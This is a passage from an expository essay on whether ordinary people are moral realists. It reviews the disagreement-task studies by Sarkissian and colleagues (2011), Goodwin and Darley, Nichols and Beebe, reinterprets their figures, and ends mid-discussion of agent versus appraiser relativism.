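# Do ordinary people believe in objective moral truth? The disagreement task of Sarkissian et al. (2011) and what it measures

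## What is moral realism, and why ask ordinary people about it?

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or feels. A realist who says that stealing is wrong means that it would still be wrong if everyone, including the victims, approved of it. Philosophers have argued about this view since at least the ancient Greeks, but many on both sides have agreed that people who have never studied philosophy already think and talk about right and wrong as realists.

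That is a claim about what people in fact think, and over the last two decades or so psychologists and philosophers have begun to test it with surveys. In 2011 Sarkissian, Park and colleagues, in *Folk Moral Relativism*, described two people who judge the same act differently and asked students whether at least one of the two must be wrong. The students agreed less as one of the two became more foreign, from a classmate to an Amazonian warrior to an extraterrestrial. The researchers took this to mean that people have no fixed commitment to realism. Whether it does mean that depends on what their question measures, and to see the difficulty one needs a few distinctions that philosophers draw between theories of morality. (Researchers in this area mostly write "objectivism" for what philosophers call realism. The two words name the same view.)

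### The rival positions

Pölzler (2016), in *Revisiting Folk Moral Realism*, sorts the positions using three questions borrowed from the philosopher Michael Huemer. Can a sentence like "stealing is wrong" be true or false? If so, are any such sentences true? And if some are, are they true independently of the attitudes of every observer, actual or hypothetical? A realist answers yes to all three. An anti-realist answers no to one of them, and which one determines the kind of anti-realism.

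Noncognitivists deny that moral statements can be true or false. In their view, someone who says "stealing is wrong" expresses disapproval, or some other attitude, and doesn't describe anything. A. J. Ayer compared the sentence to "Stealing money: Boo!", which can be insincere or badly timed but not false.

Error theorists, of whom J. L. Mackie is the best known, agree with realists that someone who says "Stealing is wrong" is trying to state a fact, but they think there are no moral facts. They therefore take every moral sentence to be false, much as an atheist takes every sentence about what God wants to be false.

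Subjectivists think that "stealing is wrong" can be true, and that the attitudes or beliefs of some person or group make it true, but they differ over whose attitudes count. For an individual subjectivist, the sentence is true when Anna says it if she believes that stealing is wrong. For a cultural relativist, its truth depends on whether the speaker's culture mostly condemns stealing or mostly accepts it. For response-dependence theorists, it depends on how people would react under certain conditions, for instance whether an ideally informed and impartial observer would disapprove. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* defines relativism a little more broadly than cultural relativists do, as the view that moral judgments are true or false only relative to some standpoint, such as that of a culture or a historical period, and that no standpoint is specially privileged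 over the others.

Moral realism, a view about what makes moral claims true, is easily confused with universalism, the view that true moral claims hold for everyone everywhere. Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, point out that a person could hold either view without the other. Someone could think that the ban on stealing has no objective basis and still apply it to every human being. A response-dependence theorist who believes that all normal people would recoil from theft is in roughly this position. Someone else could think it an objective truth that right and wrong vary from one society to the next. Goodwin and Darley expect universalism and objectivism to go together in most people's minds, which seems likely enough, but a study that measures only one of them leaves the other untested.

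In 2003 Shaun Nichols and Trisha Folds-Bennett asked children aged four to six whether it was good for a monkey to help a hurt monkey "way back then, before there were people". This question is about whether moral claims hold across time, and Pölzler argues that a child's answer is not evidence for or against the child believing in moral realism.

Most of the surveys discussed below measure exclusionary judgment, which is narrower than realism or universalism. Beebe (2021) uses the term in *The Empirical Case for Folk Indexical Moral Relativism* for the judgment that two opposed claims cannot both be true. Sarkissian and colleagues open their paper with an example. If one person claims that the number 2,377 is prime and another claims that it isn't, one of them is mistaken. But if one person calls January a winter month and another calls it a summer month, both are right if the first lives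 in Norway and the second in Australia. A listener can tell that the claims about the number exclude each other without knowing anything about the speakers, but has to know where the speakers live to decide whether the claims about January do.

Realists think that "stealing is wrong" is like the claim about the number, so two people who disagree about it can't both be right, wherever they come from. But if two people can't both be right, it doesn't follow that the answer is independent of convention. Two Americans who disagree about which side of the road to drive on can't both be right either, and only a convention determines which of them is.

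### Why philosophers take ordinary people to be realists

Philosophers on nearly every side of the debate over moral realism think that ordinary people believe in objective moral truth. Michael Smith wrote in 1994 that ordinary people "seem to think moral questions have correct answers", and that they take objective moral facts to make those answers correct. The realists David Brink and Russ Shafer-Landau agree, and Brink adds that much of our moral practice rests on the assumption that there are objective moral truths. Even Simon Blackburn, a noncognitivist, grants that we think about moral evaluations as though "there is a truth to be found". Mackie held that the ordinary speaker means to describe an act as it is in itself, in a way "not contingent upon any desire or preference or policy or choice". His error theory depends on this claim, because ordinary speakers can't be in error about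 objective values unless they believe in them.

Sarkissian (2016), in *Aspects of Folk Morality*, gives likely reasons why so many people who disagree about the nature of morality agree that ordinary people believe in objective moral truth. People state moral claims without qualification: they say that murder is wrong, not that it is wrong insofar as one values human life. They treat moral disputes as something to settle with reasons, which they rarely do when they disagree about whether a drink tastes good. Moral judgments also feel forceful in a way that other evaluations often don't. Finally, most people in the English-speaking world have believed in a god who lays down a fixed moral law, a factor that Sarkissian thinks philosophers underestimate.

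These observations are only weak evidence. Noncognitivists can also explain the felt force of moral judgments, and a cultural relativist might leave out "by our standards" for the same reason that a Norwegian who says it is summer leaves out "in the northern hemisphere". The National Humanities Center's *Do People Actually Believe in Objective Moral Truths?* (2010) makes the blunter complaint that philosophers had offered no real evidence that ordinary people are realists and had simply assumed it. "No real evidence" is a bit strong, but hardly anyone had asked them.

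The assumption matters because philosophers base an argument on it. Pölzler et al. (2022) call this the presumptive argument, and it goes roughly as follows.

1. When ordinary people judge an act to be wrong, it seems to them that they are stating an objective moral truth.
2. If things seem to be a certain way, we have prima facie reason to believe that they are that way, meaning a reason that stands until something defeats it.
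3. So we have prima facie reason to believe that there are objective moral truths.

Jonathan Dancy argues that we experience moral value as part of the world, and that we should take this experience at face value "in the absence of contrary considerations". Similarly, a wall that looks red gives us reason to think that it is red, until we learn that a red lamp is shining on it. If the argument works, realists need only answer objections, while their opponents have to explain why a belief that nearly everyone holds is false. Pölzler observes that most philosophers who work on these questions, including opponents of realism such as Mackie and Blackburn, have accepted this burden of proof.

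Critics can challenge either premise of the argument. Richard Joyce and Don Loeb doubt that the way morality seems to people is much evidence of what morality is. Surveys can't settle that dispute, but they do bear on the first premise, that morality seems objective to ordinary people. If that premise is false, realism could still be true, but realists would lose their initial advantage and would need positive evidence for their view, like everyone else.

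Pölzler separates three things that philosophers have meant by the first premise: moral judgments feel objective when people make them, moral practice presupposes objective truths, and people believe in such truths. A questionnaire measures the beliefs most directly. Using it to draw conclusions about the feeling or the practice involves more guesswork.

To test the premise, researchers need a version of it that rules something out. One such version is the uniform realism claim, that ordinary people treat moral questions in general as having one objective answer. Moss et al. (2025) describe philosophers as having assumed that ordinary objectivism holds uniformly across people and circumstances. The claim has to be uniform because the traditional positions are theories about the meaning of moral sentences, and each gives all moral sentences the same kind of meaning. Pölzler points out that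 a person who is a realist about theft and a subjectivist about abortion therefore counts as neither a realist nor an anti-realist in the traditional sense.

The uniform realism claim predicts that people told of two people who disagree about a moral question will say that at least one of them is mistaken. They should say so as readily about euthanasia as about bank robbery, and whether the two are neighbours or strangers. Sarkissian grants that a charitable reading of the claim allows for outliers and leaves open how large a minority would be too large, so counting how many people sound like realists is not a very sharp test. Finding that the same person gives different answers about different acts, or that answers shift with who is disagreeing, would be more informative.

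### The disagreement studies before 2011

Smith also supplied the idea behind the surveys. He wrote that if one person says an act is right in certain circumstances and another says it is not, we take it that at most one of their judgments is true. Researchers turned this into the disagreement task, in which participants read about two people with opposed moral judgments and say whether both could be right or at least one must be wrong. Goodwin and Darley chose this indirect method because they thought that if they asked people outright whether they were objectivists, each person would interpret the question differently and nobody could tell how.

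Wainryb, Shaw and colleagues (2004), in *Children's Thinking About Diversity of Belief in the Early School Years*, used the task with 96 children in an American city, 32 each at about ages five, seven and nine. An interviewer first asked for the child's own view, for example on whether it is okay to hit and kick other children. The child then saw a drawing of two characters and heard that Sarah believes "it's okay to hit and kick other children" while Sophie believes it's wrong. After checking that the child remembered who believed what, the interviewer asked whether only one belief was right or both were, and why. Half the children heard about breaking other children's toys instead.

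All of the five- and seven-year-olds said that only one belief was right, as did 30 of the 32 nine-year-olds (94%). When the interviewer asked why, nearly all of the children talked about fairness or harm.

The children also heard about a disagreement over taste, such as whether chocolate ice cream is yummy. Among the nine-year-olds, 94% said that both sides could be right about taste, so they were clearly able to give that answer and chose not to give it about hitting. Only 35% of the five-year-olds said that both sides could be right about taste, so their unanimity about hitting may partly come from a general reluctance to call two opposed beliefs right. The answers also don't simply reflect intolerance. The interviewers asked separately whether it was okay for a character to hold the belief that the child rejected. Among the seven-year-olds, 81% said yes for a false belief about whether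 pencils fall up or down, and 16% said yes for the belief that hitting is fine. Still, the moral examples were hitting and breaking toys, which few adults would defend.

Goodwin and Darley tried a wider range of moral questions on Princeton students. In their first experiment, 50 undergraduates rated how far they agreed with 26 statements about ethics, social convention, taste and fact, and marked each one as true, false, or "an opinion or attitude". The experimenter then picked five statements, two of them ethical, on which the student had a strong view, and told the student that another person in the research sharply disagreed. Students could reply that "the other person is surely mistaken", that "it is possible that neither you nor the other person is mistaken", or that they might be mistaken themselves, or they could choose "other". The second experiment, with 76 students, was nearly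 the same, but instead of choosing between true, false and opinion, students said whether there can be a correct answer as to whether each statement is true. Goodwin and Darley made this change because a student could have chosen "opinion" just to signal doubt.

The two psychologists combined each student's answers to the two questions into a score from 1 to 3. Students scored 3 if they said both that a statement was true, or had a correct answer, and that the other person was surely mistaken. In the first experiment, the averages were 2.91 for factual statements, 2.56 for ethical ones, 2.00 for conventions and 1.34 for tastes. In the second, the averages for ethical (2.60) and factual (2.70) statements did not differ significantly.

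Sarkissian and colleagues summarise all this by saying that 70% of participants answered, in the moral cases, that the other person had to be wrong. Beebe objects that the Princeton paper never gives the answers to the disagreement question by themselves, only scores that mix them with answers to the other question. That is right about the headline numbers. But the paper breaks down the scores for ethical statements finely enough to add the answers up again:

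| Status of the ethical statement | Reaction to the disagreement | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false / has a correct answer | Other person surely mistaken | 49 | 107 |
| True or false / has a correct answer | I could be the one mistaken | 1 | 0 |
| True or false / has a correct answer | Neither need be mistaken | 11 | 12 |
| Opinion / no correct answer | Other person surely mistaken | 17 | 4 |
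| Opinion / no correct answer | Neither need be mistaken | 11 | 21 |
| Could not be classified | | 11 | 8 |
| Total responses | | 100 | 152 |

The 70% in the Princeton paper is the share of responses in the second experiment that earned the top combined score (107 of 152). The share that said "surely mistaken", whatever the student had said about the statement's status, was 66 of 100 in the first experiment and 111 of 152 (73%) in the second. The combined share is 177 of 252, also 70%, which agrees with the figure of around 70% that Pölzler obtained by personal communication. So the number in the 2011 paper is about right, partly by luck. But it is a share of responses, and each student gave two, so it doesn't follow that 70% of the students were consistent.

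A bigger problem is that the 70% mostly reflects what Princeton students think about robbery and cheating. The experimenter chose statements on which the student already had a strong view, so the same few kept coming up. In the second experiment, 97% of the students had to react to someone who disagreed about cheating on a lifeguard exam, and 89% to someone who disagreed about robbing a bank to pay for a holiday. No one in either experiment faced a disagreement about abortion.

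The students were much less uniform on the wider set of statements. In the first experiment, 68% marked as true the statement that opening gunfire on a crowded street is morally bad. For the statement that early abortion is permissible, 2% marked it true, 6% marked it false, and 92% called it an opinion. In the second experiment, 83% thought there could be a correct answer about the bank robbery, against 22% for abortion and 17% for helping a terminally ill friend to die. Only 13 of the 50 students in the first experiment, and 9 of the 76 in the second, put all eight ethical statements in the same category. Goodwin and Darley concluded that lay views of ethics are "not monolithic" and depend on the content of the particular belief. Pölzler calls people with this pattern metaethical pluralists. Metaethical pluralism is the hypothesis that the same person treats some moral questions as objective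 and others as not, which conflicts directly with the claim that ordinary people are uniformly realists.

Objectivism also varied between people. Students who said that a supreme being had ordained their moral beliefs scored higher than the others. The highest scores, averaging 2.95, came from 12 students who grounded their ethics in God and either denied that there could be right and wrong without God or were unsure. The 84 students who gave no religious grounding averaged 2.43. This fits the suggestion that religion is one source of ordinary realism, although 12 people is a small sample and a correlation can't show which belief came first. In a third experiment, a web survey of 247 students about a donation, a false alibi and an abortion, the scores for the three stories were so weakly related that the psychologists had to analyse them separately.

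In these studies, the person who disagreed was usually much like the participant. For the students it was another participant in the same research, for half of the children another first grader, and for the other children a grown-up. In Shaun Nichols's 2004 paper *After Objectivity*, undergraduates instead read about a disagreement between John and Fred, who "are members of different cultures". John says that it is okay to hit people just because one feels like it, and that everyone he knows agrees. Fred says that it is not okay, and that everyone he knows agrees with him. The undergraduates could answer that John was right and Fred wrong, that Fred was right and John wrong, or that "there is no fact of the matter about unqualified claims" like John's, since different cultures believe different things.

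In this experiment, 42.5% of the students chose the option that there is no fact of the matter. In three further experiments, some of which used general rules such as the wrongness of torturing puppies for fun, the share was 30%, 32% and 22%. Nichols excluded students who seemed to think that even ordinary physical facts depend on what a culture believes, so these figures don't include people who are relativists about everything. A fifth experiment had the clearest wording, because its options included the phrase "objective fact, independent of what different people think". Pölzler reports that a third of the students in it took the relativist side, whereas Beebe says that Nichols never gave the split. This discrepancy matters little, since a third of the 22 participants would be only about seven people.

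Sarkissian and colleagues cite Nichols's study as further evidence for ordinary realism. They describe the story about hitting and say that about 78% of participants picked John or Fred. That figure seems to come from the fourth experiment, in which 22% chose the relativist option. Sarkissian later gave 57% for the hitting story. Nichols himself denied that the results showed a clear tendency towards realism. The 2011 summary also leaves out that John and Fred come from different cultures. The omission is odd, since the 2011 hypothesis was that earlier researchers had found so much apparent realism because the people in their stories shared a culture. Described correctly, Nichols's results fit that hypothesis better than they fit the summary's claim of ordinary realism.

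These results don't establish that cultural distance matters. Among the Princeton students, 55 of 252 responses (22%) were that neither side need be mistaken, and Nichols's shares range from that level to nearly twice it. But Nichols's students read about different acts and chose from different options, and the option that there is no fact of the matter included a small argument for relativism. Any of these differences could account for the gap. In 2011, Sarkissian and colleagues tested whether cultural distance matters by keeping the acts and the question the same and changing only the person who disagrees.

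## What did the 2011 participants read, and how did their answers change?

Sarkissian and colleagues ran the experiment because they suspected that people can sound like realists simply because nobody has asked them about the right case. They used the seasons as an example. If researchers asked Americans whether two people who disagree about January being a winter month can both be right, the Americans would presumably picture two other Americans and say no. That wouldn't show that they think January is a winter month everywhere. Many of them know that it is summer in Australia, but they had no reason to think about Australia when answering.

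The researchers made the same point about the claim that a day has 24 hours. Someone may at first think the claim is plainly true and that anyone who denies it is mistaken. If she then considers that some planets rotate faster than Earth and others more slowly, she may decide that a day just happens to have 24 hours here, and that someone on another planet could correctly give a different number.

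They suggested that moral questions work the same way. When people think only about others much like themselves, they will say that one of two opponents must be wrong. The more seriously they consider people with radically different values or ways of life, the more they will feel that neither opponent has to be wrong. If so, the earlier studies couldn't have found much relativism, because the opponents in them were too alike.

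Pölzler argues that a culture can have only one majority view, so when two people from the same culture disagree, a cultural relativist has to say that one of them is mistaken, just as a realist does. The opponents in the Princeton experiments and the 2004 interviews with children shared a culture, so neither task could separate realists from cultural relativists. The tasks could only identify individual subjectivists.

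A second source of the hypothesis was a pattern in who gives relativist answers. Joshua Knobe, one of the five researchers, described it in the essay for the National Humanities Center. Adam Feltz and Edward Cokely had found more relativist answers among people who scored high on openness to experience, a standard personality trait. Goodwin and Darley had found more among people who could solve puzzles that require working through several possibilities. College students also gave more relativist answers than young children or the middle-aged. Knobe thought all three patterns might arise because people lean towards relativism to the extent that they open their minds to other perspectives. A commenter on the essay objected that philosophers are good at thinking of possibilities, yet most of them seem to reject relativism. Correlations couldn't settle the matter, so the researchers decided to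 vary at random which perspectives people considered.

Both analogies use sentences that don't specify where they apply, a weakness that matters for interpreting the results. "January is a winter month in the northern hemisphere" is true whoever says it, and an Australian who denies it is wrong. Another commenter on Knobe's essay made a similar point about the day, writing that it seems objectively true that an Earth day has 24 Earth hours. Someone who thinks both speakers are right about January has only noticed that they are talking about different places, so she needn't be a relativist in any interesting sense.

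In the 2011 stories, by contrast, the two judges are talking about the same act by the same man, as Knobe stresses in *Is Morality Relative?*, a popular account in The Philosophers' Magazine. Two people can't both be right about whether it is winter in New York just because one of them lives in Sydney. If both judges can be right about the same killing, each judge's claim must be true relative to that judge's own standards, which is a bolder idea than anything in the seasons example.

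### The questionnaire

The first participants were 223 students in introductory philosophy courses at Baruch College in New York, who filled in a questionnaire after class. The researchers randomly assigned each student one of three versions, all of which described the same two acts. In one, "Horace finds his youngest child extremely unattractive and therefore kills him." In the other, Dylan stabs a random stranger in the street to test how sharp his expensive new knife is. The researchers included the stabbing to check that the result wasn't specific to the killing.

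For each act, the student imagined a classmate who thought it was morally wrong and a second judge who thought it was morally permissible. The versions differed only in the second judge, who was a fellow student named Sam in the same-culture version, a member of the Mamilon tribe in the other-culture version, and a Pentar in the extraterrestrial version.

The 2011 paper only summarises the descriptions of these judges. *Folk Moral Objectivism* (Sousa, Allard and colleagues, 2021) reprints them at length, using materials the original researchers supplied for a replication of a later experiment in the same series. The wording used at Baruch may have differed slightly, since Sam is a student at Duke University in the reprinted version but attended the participants' own college in the New York one.

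The researchers described Sam as an ordinary student. His parents come from Poughkeepsie, he likes the beach, college football and his friends, and after graduating he plans to travel around Europe and then work for a management consulting firm. The description ends with a line that the 2011 summary leaves out: Sam has "very different moral views than most of his fellow students". Students who read about Sam therefore already knew that his moral views were unusual, so if the other versions produced different answers, merely mentioning unusual moral views can't explain the difference. The line also gives a cultural relativist grounds for calling Sam mistaken, since the people around him disagree with him.

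The passage describes the Mamilons, an isolated tribe in the Amazon rainforest who struggle to keep their traditions while a technologically advanced civilisation controls the surrounding land. At fourteen, each child either leaves to join that civilisation or vows to uphold the tribe's way of life. Those who stay train intensively in the lore of a warrior culture at a sacred place. The passage doesn't mention killing children or stabbing strangers, so a student had to guess why a Mamilon would think either act permissible.

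The Pentars are extraterrestrials who feel no love, friendship, pleasure or pain. They devote their lives to reshaping every object they can find into a perfect pentagon. They are very rational and cooperate reliably, but they kill other Pentars when that serves the project, and turn the dead into pentagons too. Knobe adds that Pentars who become too old to work are also killed and turned into pentagons.

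The question was the same in all three versions. Students read that the researchers wanted to know whether at least one of the two judges must be wrong or whether "both of them could actually be correct". They then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that, since the classmate and Sam (or the Mamilon, or the Pentar) judged the case differently, "at least one of them must be wrong". The researchers called high ratings objectivist and low ratings relativist, with 4 as the midpoint.

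### Answers in New York and Singapore

Students who read about Sam gave an average rating of 5.4 (standard deviation 2.15). Those who read about the Mamilon averaged 4.4 (2.05), and those who read about the Pentar averaged 3.2 (2.28). Ratings did not depend on which of the two acts the students were judging. Students who gave Horace a high rating nearly always gave Dylan one too (the correlation was .82), so the researchers averaged each student's two ratings.

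The average answer fell by 2.2 points from Sam to the Pentar, about one standard deviation, which is a large drop for a survey experiment. The researchers report an effect size of η² = .16 (eta squared), which means that the version a student read accounts for 16% of the variation in the answers. The drops from Sam to the Mamilon (p < .05) and from the Mamilon to the Pentar (p < .01) were each statistically significant. But the standard deviation was above 2 in every group, on a scale where it could hardly exceed 3, so students who read the same story disagreed a great deal. The average of 4.4 for the Mamilon therefore doesn't mean that most students were undecided.

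All of these students were American undergraduates. The philosopher Brian Leiter, commenting on Knobe's essay, called Western college students notorious for "unreflective relativism". That is a fair reason not to generalise from their average answers to everyone else's, but it doesn't explain the pattern in those answers. Someone who thinks one moral opinion is as good as another should have said that Sam and the classmate could both be right, and most of the students evidently didn't.

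The researchers themselves raised the other worry, that American students might think it politically incorrect to call another culture's moral judgments wrong. They therefore gave the same materials to 151 philosophy students at the National University of Singapore, reasoning that Singaporean culture puts less weight on the individual and more on communal norms.

The answers in Singapore also depended on the version, but much more weakly. The effect was only just significant (p = .05), meaning that if the version made no difference, chance would still produce gaps at least this large about one time in twenty. The version accounts for 4% of the variation in answers, a quarter of the New York figure. The researchers don't report comparisons between pairs of versions for Singapore, so it isn't clear which of the three differ. They write that the Singaporean pattern mirrored the American one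 and gives "strong reason" to doubt that the effect is an American idiosyncrasy, though "some reason" would be fairer. The result is evidence that the effect isn't confined to the United States, and a hint that its size varies a lot from place to place.

The weak result may have a simpler explanation. The researchers write that they used the same materials as in New York, and they mention no changes to Sam. If students in Singapore read about a young man who loves college football and whose parents come from Poughkeepsie, the judge in the same-culture version was a foreigner to them, and the experiment lost part of the contrast it depended on.

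The Pentar results are probably better evidence than the Singapore results against the idea that politeness explains the students' answers. Students in Singapore could also have been reluctant to criticise other cultures. But few students anywhere would think it impolite to criticise a being that makes pentagons out of its dead colleagues. Yet the New York students were least willing to say that at least one of the two judges must be wrong when a Pentar disagreed with the classmate.

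### Showing one person all three judges

In New York and Singapore, each student read only one version. Because the versions were randomly assigned, it is reasonable to infer that the same students would have answered differently had they read another one, but we can't tell whether they would have stood by the difference. People's answers often shift with features of a question that they would regard as irrelevant. The researchers cite earlier work by Christopher Hsee and colleagues in which differences of this kind vanished when participants saw all the cases together, because the participants recognised the difference as a bias and corrected it. If students think the judge's background has no bearing on whether two opposed judgments can both be right, they should give all three cases the same rating when they see Sam, the Mamilon and the Pentar side by side. One commenter on Knobe's essay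 suspected that this might happen.

In the third study, 61 psychology students at the College of Charleston in South Carolina answered all three versions online, in one of three orders, so that each judge came first for some students. The averages were 5.2 for Sam, 4.3 for the Mamilon and 3.7 for the Pentar, with standard deviations of about 2. The drop was statistically significant (p < .001). On average, students who had just said that two classmates can't both be right were still willing to say that a classmate and a Pentar can. The researchers inferred that participants "seem actually to think that it is right to offer these different responses".

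That inference is reasonable, and it makes the shift hard to dismiss as a slip. The effect size here, η² = .28, isn't comparable with the smaller figure from New York. When the same people answer every version, the analysis can remove the variation that comes from some people giving higher ratings than others across the board, so the version explains a larger share of what remains. The drop from Sam to the Pentar was 1.5 points on the scale, compared with 2.2 in New York. It may have been smaller because a few students did correct themselves, or because students in Charleston are different.

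Showing all three versions also has a drawback: a student who receives three nearly identical questionnaires, in which only the judge changes, can easily guess that the judge is supposed to matter. One way to check for this is to compare only the version each student saw first, which amounts to repeating the New York experiment on a small scale. The researchers don't report that comparison, or whether the order made any difference. Still, the two studies complement each other, because the drop appeared in New York without that clue and in Charleston among students who could see the contrast and had a chance to reject it.

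### Does a shared culture produce the objectivist answers?

Earlier studies had found that people think one of two opponents must be wrong. The researchers concluded from the New York results that this finding "only arises under certain quite specific conditions", namely when the two opponents come from the same culture.

Nichols's 2004 experiments are a problem for this. John and Fred came from different cultures, yet in each experiment most of the students he counted said that one speaker was right and the other wrong. Each speaker also insisted that everyone he knew agreed with him, which ought to have encouraged relativism. Ayars and Nichols, in *Rational learners and metaethics*, report experiments in which people use consensus as evidence about whether a moral claim is universally true, and John and Fred describe consensus within each culture and conflict between the two. In the 2011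 stories, by contrast, a student learns what one Mamilon thinks about Horace and has to guess whether the rest of the tribe agrees.

Taken literally, then, the diagnosis is false, because objectivist answers can be in the majority when the speakers come from different cultures. But the data conflict less than this suggests. The average for the Mamilon was 4.4 in New York and 4.3 in Charleston, both slightly above the midpoint. Averages like these are about what one would expect if a little over half of the students agreed that one judge must be wrong, and that share would be close to the 57% who sided with John or Fred in Nichols's story about hitting people. The objectivist majority was larger in his other experiments, so the difference between a modest majority and a larger one still needs explaining.

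Part of the explanation may be that Nichols's students learned little about the two cultures except that they differed. The two men had ordinary English names and argued in English, so a student could easily have pictured a Texan and a Londoner. The 2011 researchers say they tried to make the judge's society as vivid and compelling as they could, rather than just state that it was different. This would be their best reply to Nichols. It fits the example of the seasons, where what matters is whether the listener actually thinks of Australia, and Knobe's remark that people's answers depend on "an imaginative engagement with the question at hand".

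But the reply changes the hypothesis, which originally said that people give objectivist answers when the judges share a culture, and now says that they do so unless something makes them imagine a very different way of life in some detail. The two versions make different predictions about a Mamilon whom the story merely calls "a member of another culture", and none of the six studies in the 2011 paper included such a judge. To test them, researchers would have to give half of the participants only that label and the other half the full description, and ask everyone the same question.

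The two tasks also had different answer options. In Nichols's story, students could say that hitting people for no reason is not okay only by choosing the option on which Fred is right and John is wrong. The relativist option included a short argument for relativism, so choosing it meant accepting that argument too. The 2011 students could give a relativist answer by circling a low number, without endorsing any theory. The scale gave them no way to condemn Horace, so circling a low number didn't mean passing up a chance to do so. The difference in options alone could have produced more objectivist answers in Nichols's experiments, whatever the students believed about cultures.

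Nichols also excluded students who seemed to think that even physical facts vary with culture. Sarkissian and colleagues did not exclude such students from their first three studies, which would lower their averages in every version but can't explain why the averages differ between versions. Differences between the student bodies are a less likely explanation because, according to a comment on Knobe's essay, Nichols's participants were undergraduates at the College of Charleston, where the third of the 2011 studies also took place.

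The other half of the diagnosis, that people give objectivist answers when the judges share a culture, fares worse than the half that Nichols's results call into question. In *From Punishment to Universalism*, Rose and Nichols asked the 2011 question almost word for word about two classmates. Their 71 participants, American adults recruited online, read about either a man who discriminates against someone because of race or a man who helps a terminally ill friend to die. On a scale from 1 to 6, with a midpoint of 3.5, the average was 3.79 for discrimination and 3.02 for euthanasia. On the 7-point scale used in 2011, those averages would be about 4.3 and 3.4. So participants gave roughly the same answer about two classmates who disagreed about euthanasia as the 2011 participants gave about a classmate and a Pentar who disagreed about infanticide.

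The comparison is rough. The participants were 38 years old on average, so the phrase "your classmate" must have seemed odd to many of them. The euthanasia story also says the man "ethically assisted" in the death, which rather prejudges the issue. Still, the discrimination story has no such wording, and it came out barely above the midpoint.

Beebe found results in the same direction in a set of studies with University at Buffalo students, reported in *How Different Kinds of Disagreement Impact Folk Metaethical Judgments*. The students considered ten moral claims, ranging from the wrongness of robbing a bank for holiday money to the permissibility of early abortion. They were asked whether, if "someone" disagreed with them, both could be correct or at least one must be mistaken. Only 34% of the answers were that one must be mistaken. The share was 29% in a second group, who first rated how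 much people in their society disagree about each claim. This small difference supports the broader idea behind the 2011 study, that thinking about disagreement makes people more relativist, even though the story involved no foreign cultures.

In a third group, Beebe replaced "someone" with a particular fellow student, such as "Madeline B., a senior biology major", and the share of objectivist answers rose to 43%. In 2011, objectivist answers had become less common when the opponent was a vividly described Mamilon or Pentar. A more concrete opponent therefore doesn't always make people more relativist. This suggests that the content of the description matters as well as its vividness, as Sarkissian and colleagues would expect. The differences between Beebe's groups were small, though, and even at 43% the objectivist answer was in the minority among students imagining a disagreement with someone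 at their own university. So the high average for Sam in 2011 must owe a good deal to what Horace and Dylan did.

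## Did the 2011 study rule out simpler explanations?

A student who circles a low number when a Mamilon disagrees with a classmate may well be some kind of moral relativist, but Sarkissian and colleagues tested three other possible explanations, each in a further experiment (Studies 4, 5 and 6). She might have been wondering where Horace lives and what people there think of killing children. She might believe that nothing is objectively true, including claims about history, or she might have taken "wrong" to mean something like "unreasonable".

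### The killer's standards or the judge's

The first three studies left out where Horace and Dylan come from. The researchers thought this could matter, because people might judge an act in their own town by different standards than the same act on a different continent.

Agent relativism holds that whether an act was wrong depends on the standards of the person who performed it. Appraiser relativism holds that whether a moral judgment is true depends on the standards of the person who makes it. Quintelier, De Smet and Fessler (2013), in *The moral universalism-relativism debate*, explain the difference with an example. Susan, who is pro-choice, and Helen, who is pro-life, both have abortions. Jane, who is pro-choice, and Claudia, who is pro-life, judge what they did. For an agent relativist, Susan's abortion was permissible and Helen's was not, and anyone who says otherwise is mistaken.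 For an appraiser relativist, Jane's judgment that both abortions were permissible is true, and so is Claudia's judgment that both were wrong. Cultural relativism is one kind of appraiser relativism.

An agent relativist thinks that Horace's own standards settle whether he did wrong. Those standards give only one answer, so if two people disagree about Horace, one of them is mistaken, even if one of the two is a Pentar. An agent relativist should therefore circle a high number every time, just as a realist should. The philosopher Ángel Pinillos, commenting on Knobe's essay for the National Humanities Center, concluded that insofar as ordinary people are relativists, they are not agent relativists. That is right about the students who gave low ratings, but the task can't show how many of the students who gave high ratings were agent relativists, because the researchers counted all of those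 answers as objectivist.

In Study 4, Sarkissian and colleagues gave 118 psychology students at the College of Charleston the stories about Sam, the Mamilon and the Pentar, in varying order. (They write that they reused the questionnaire from Study 2, the Singapore study, but each student in that study read only one version. The questionnaire with all three judges comes from Study 3.) For half of the students, the man who kills his child was American and the man with the knife was a College of Charleston student. For the other half, the father was Algerian and the man with the knife was a student at the University of Algiers.

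The judge again made a large difference (p < .001, η² = .24), but the agent's nationality made no significant difference overall. The two factors had a small interaction (p = .048, η² = .03) because students gave especially high ratings when the agent was local and the judge was Sam.

The students became less willing to say that someone must be wrong as the judge became more foreign, even though they were thinking about the same act by the same man in a place they knew. So uncertainty about where Horace lives doesn't explain the earlier results.

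The lack of an overall effect of the agent is much less informative. If agent relativism is true, changing the agent can change which of two judges is right, but it can't make both of them right. The question the students answered is therefore a poor way to detect agent relativists. The students also had no reason to think that Algerians approve of killing unattractive children, so an agent relativist would have condemned both the Algerian and the American.

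The researchers say the interaction fits their hypothesis because, when the agent and both judges share a moral framework, it is natural to think that there is one right answer relative to that framework. But they also say that students evaluate each judgment by the judge's standards, not the agent's. If so, the agent's home should make no difference when the judges are Sam and a classmate, who share a framework whether the killing happens in South Carolina or Algiers. Either some students also gave weight to the agent's culture, or the interaction is a fluke, which isn't unlikely at p = .048.

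Sarkissian and colleagues admit that it may seem "a bit puzzling or bizarre" for the judge's standards to matter and the agent's not to. They point out that linguists have found similar effects elsewhere, such as in judgments of taste. In an example from Knobe's essay, one person calls caterpillars disgusting and another calls them a delicacy. If both are right, it is because of their own tastes, not the cook's.

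To identify agent relativists, researchers have to tell participants what the agent's standards are. Quintelier and colleagues did this in an experiment with American adults, about 250 of whom read a new version of the Horace story. Horace is now a Rococar, an extraterrestrial whose people value life, care nothing for beauty and think murder is wrong. Symetor is a Pentar, and in this version Pentars value beauty, care nothing for life and think murder is permissible. Each kills his youngest child for being ugly. A Pentar then says what Horace did was morally permissible, and a Rococar says the same about what Symetor did. Participants said whether each statement was true or false.

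| Answer pattern | Statement about Horace (made by a Pentar) | Statement about Symetor (made by a Rococar) | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent relativist | False | True | 22% |
| Appraiser relativist | True | False | 27% |
| Universalist | False | False | 31% |
| Permissivist | True | True | 20% |

The proportions depended heavily on the story. When other participants read about officers who whip drunken sailors on ships with different customs, 20% answered as agent relativists and 12% as appraiser relativists. When the question was whether a man had done his duty by putting his parents in a good old-age home, the figures were 64% and 4%.

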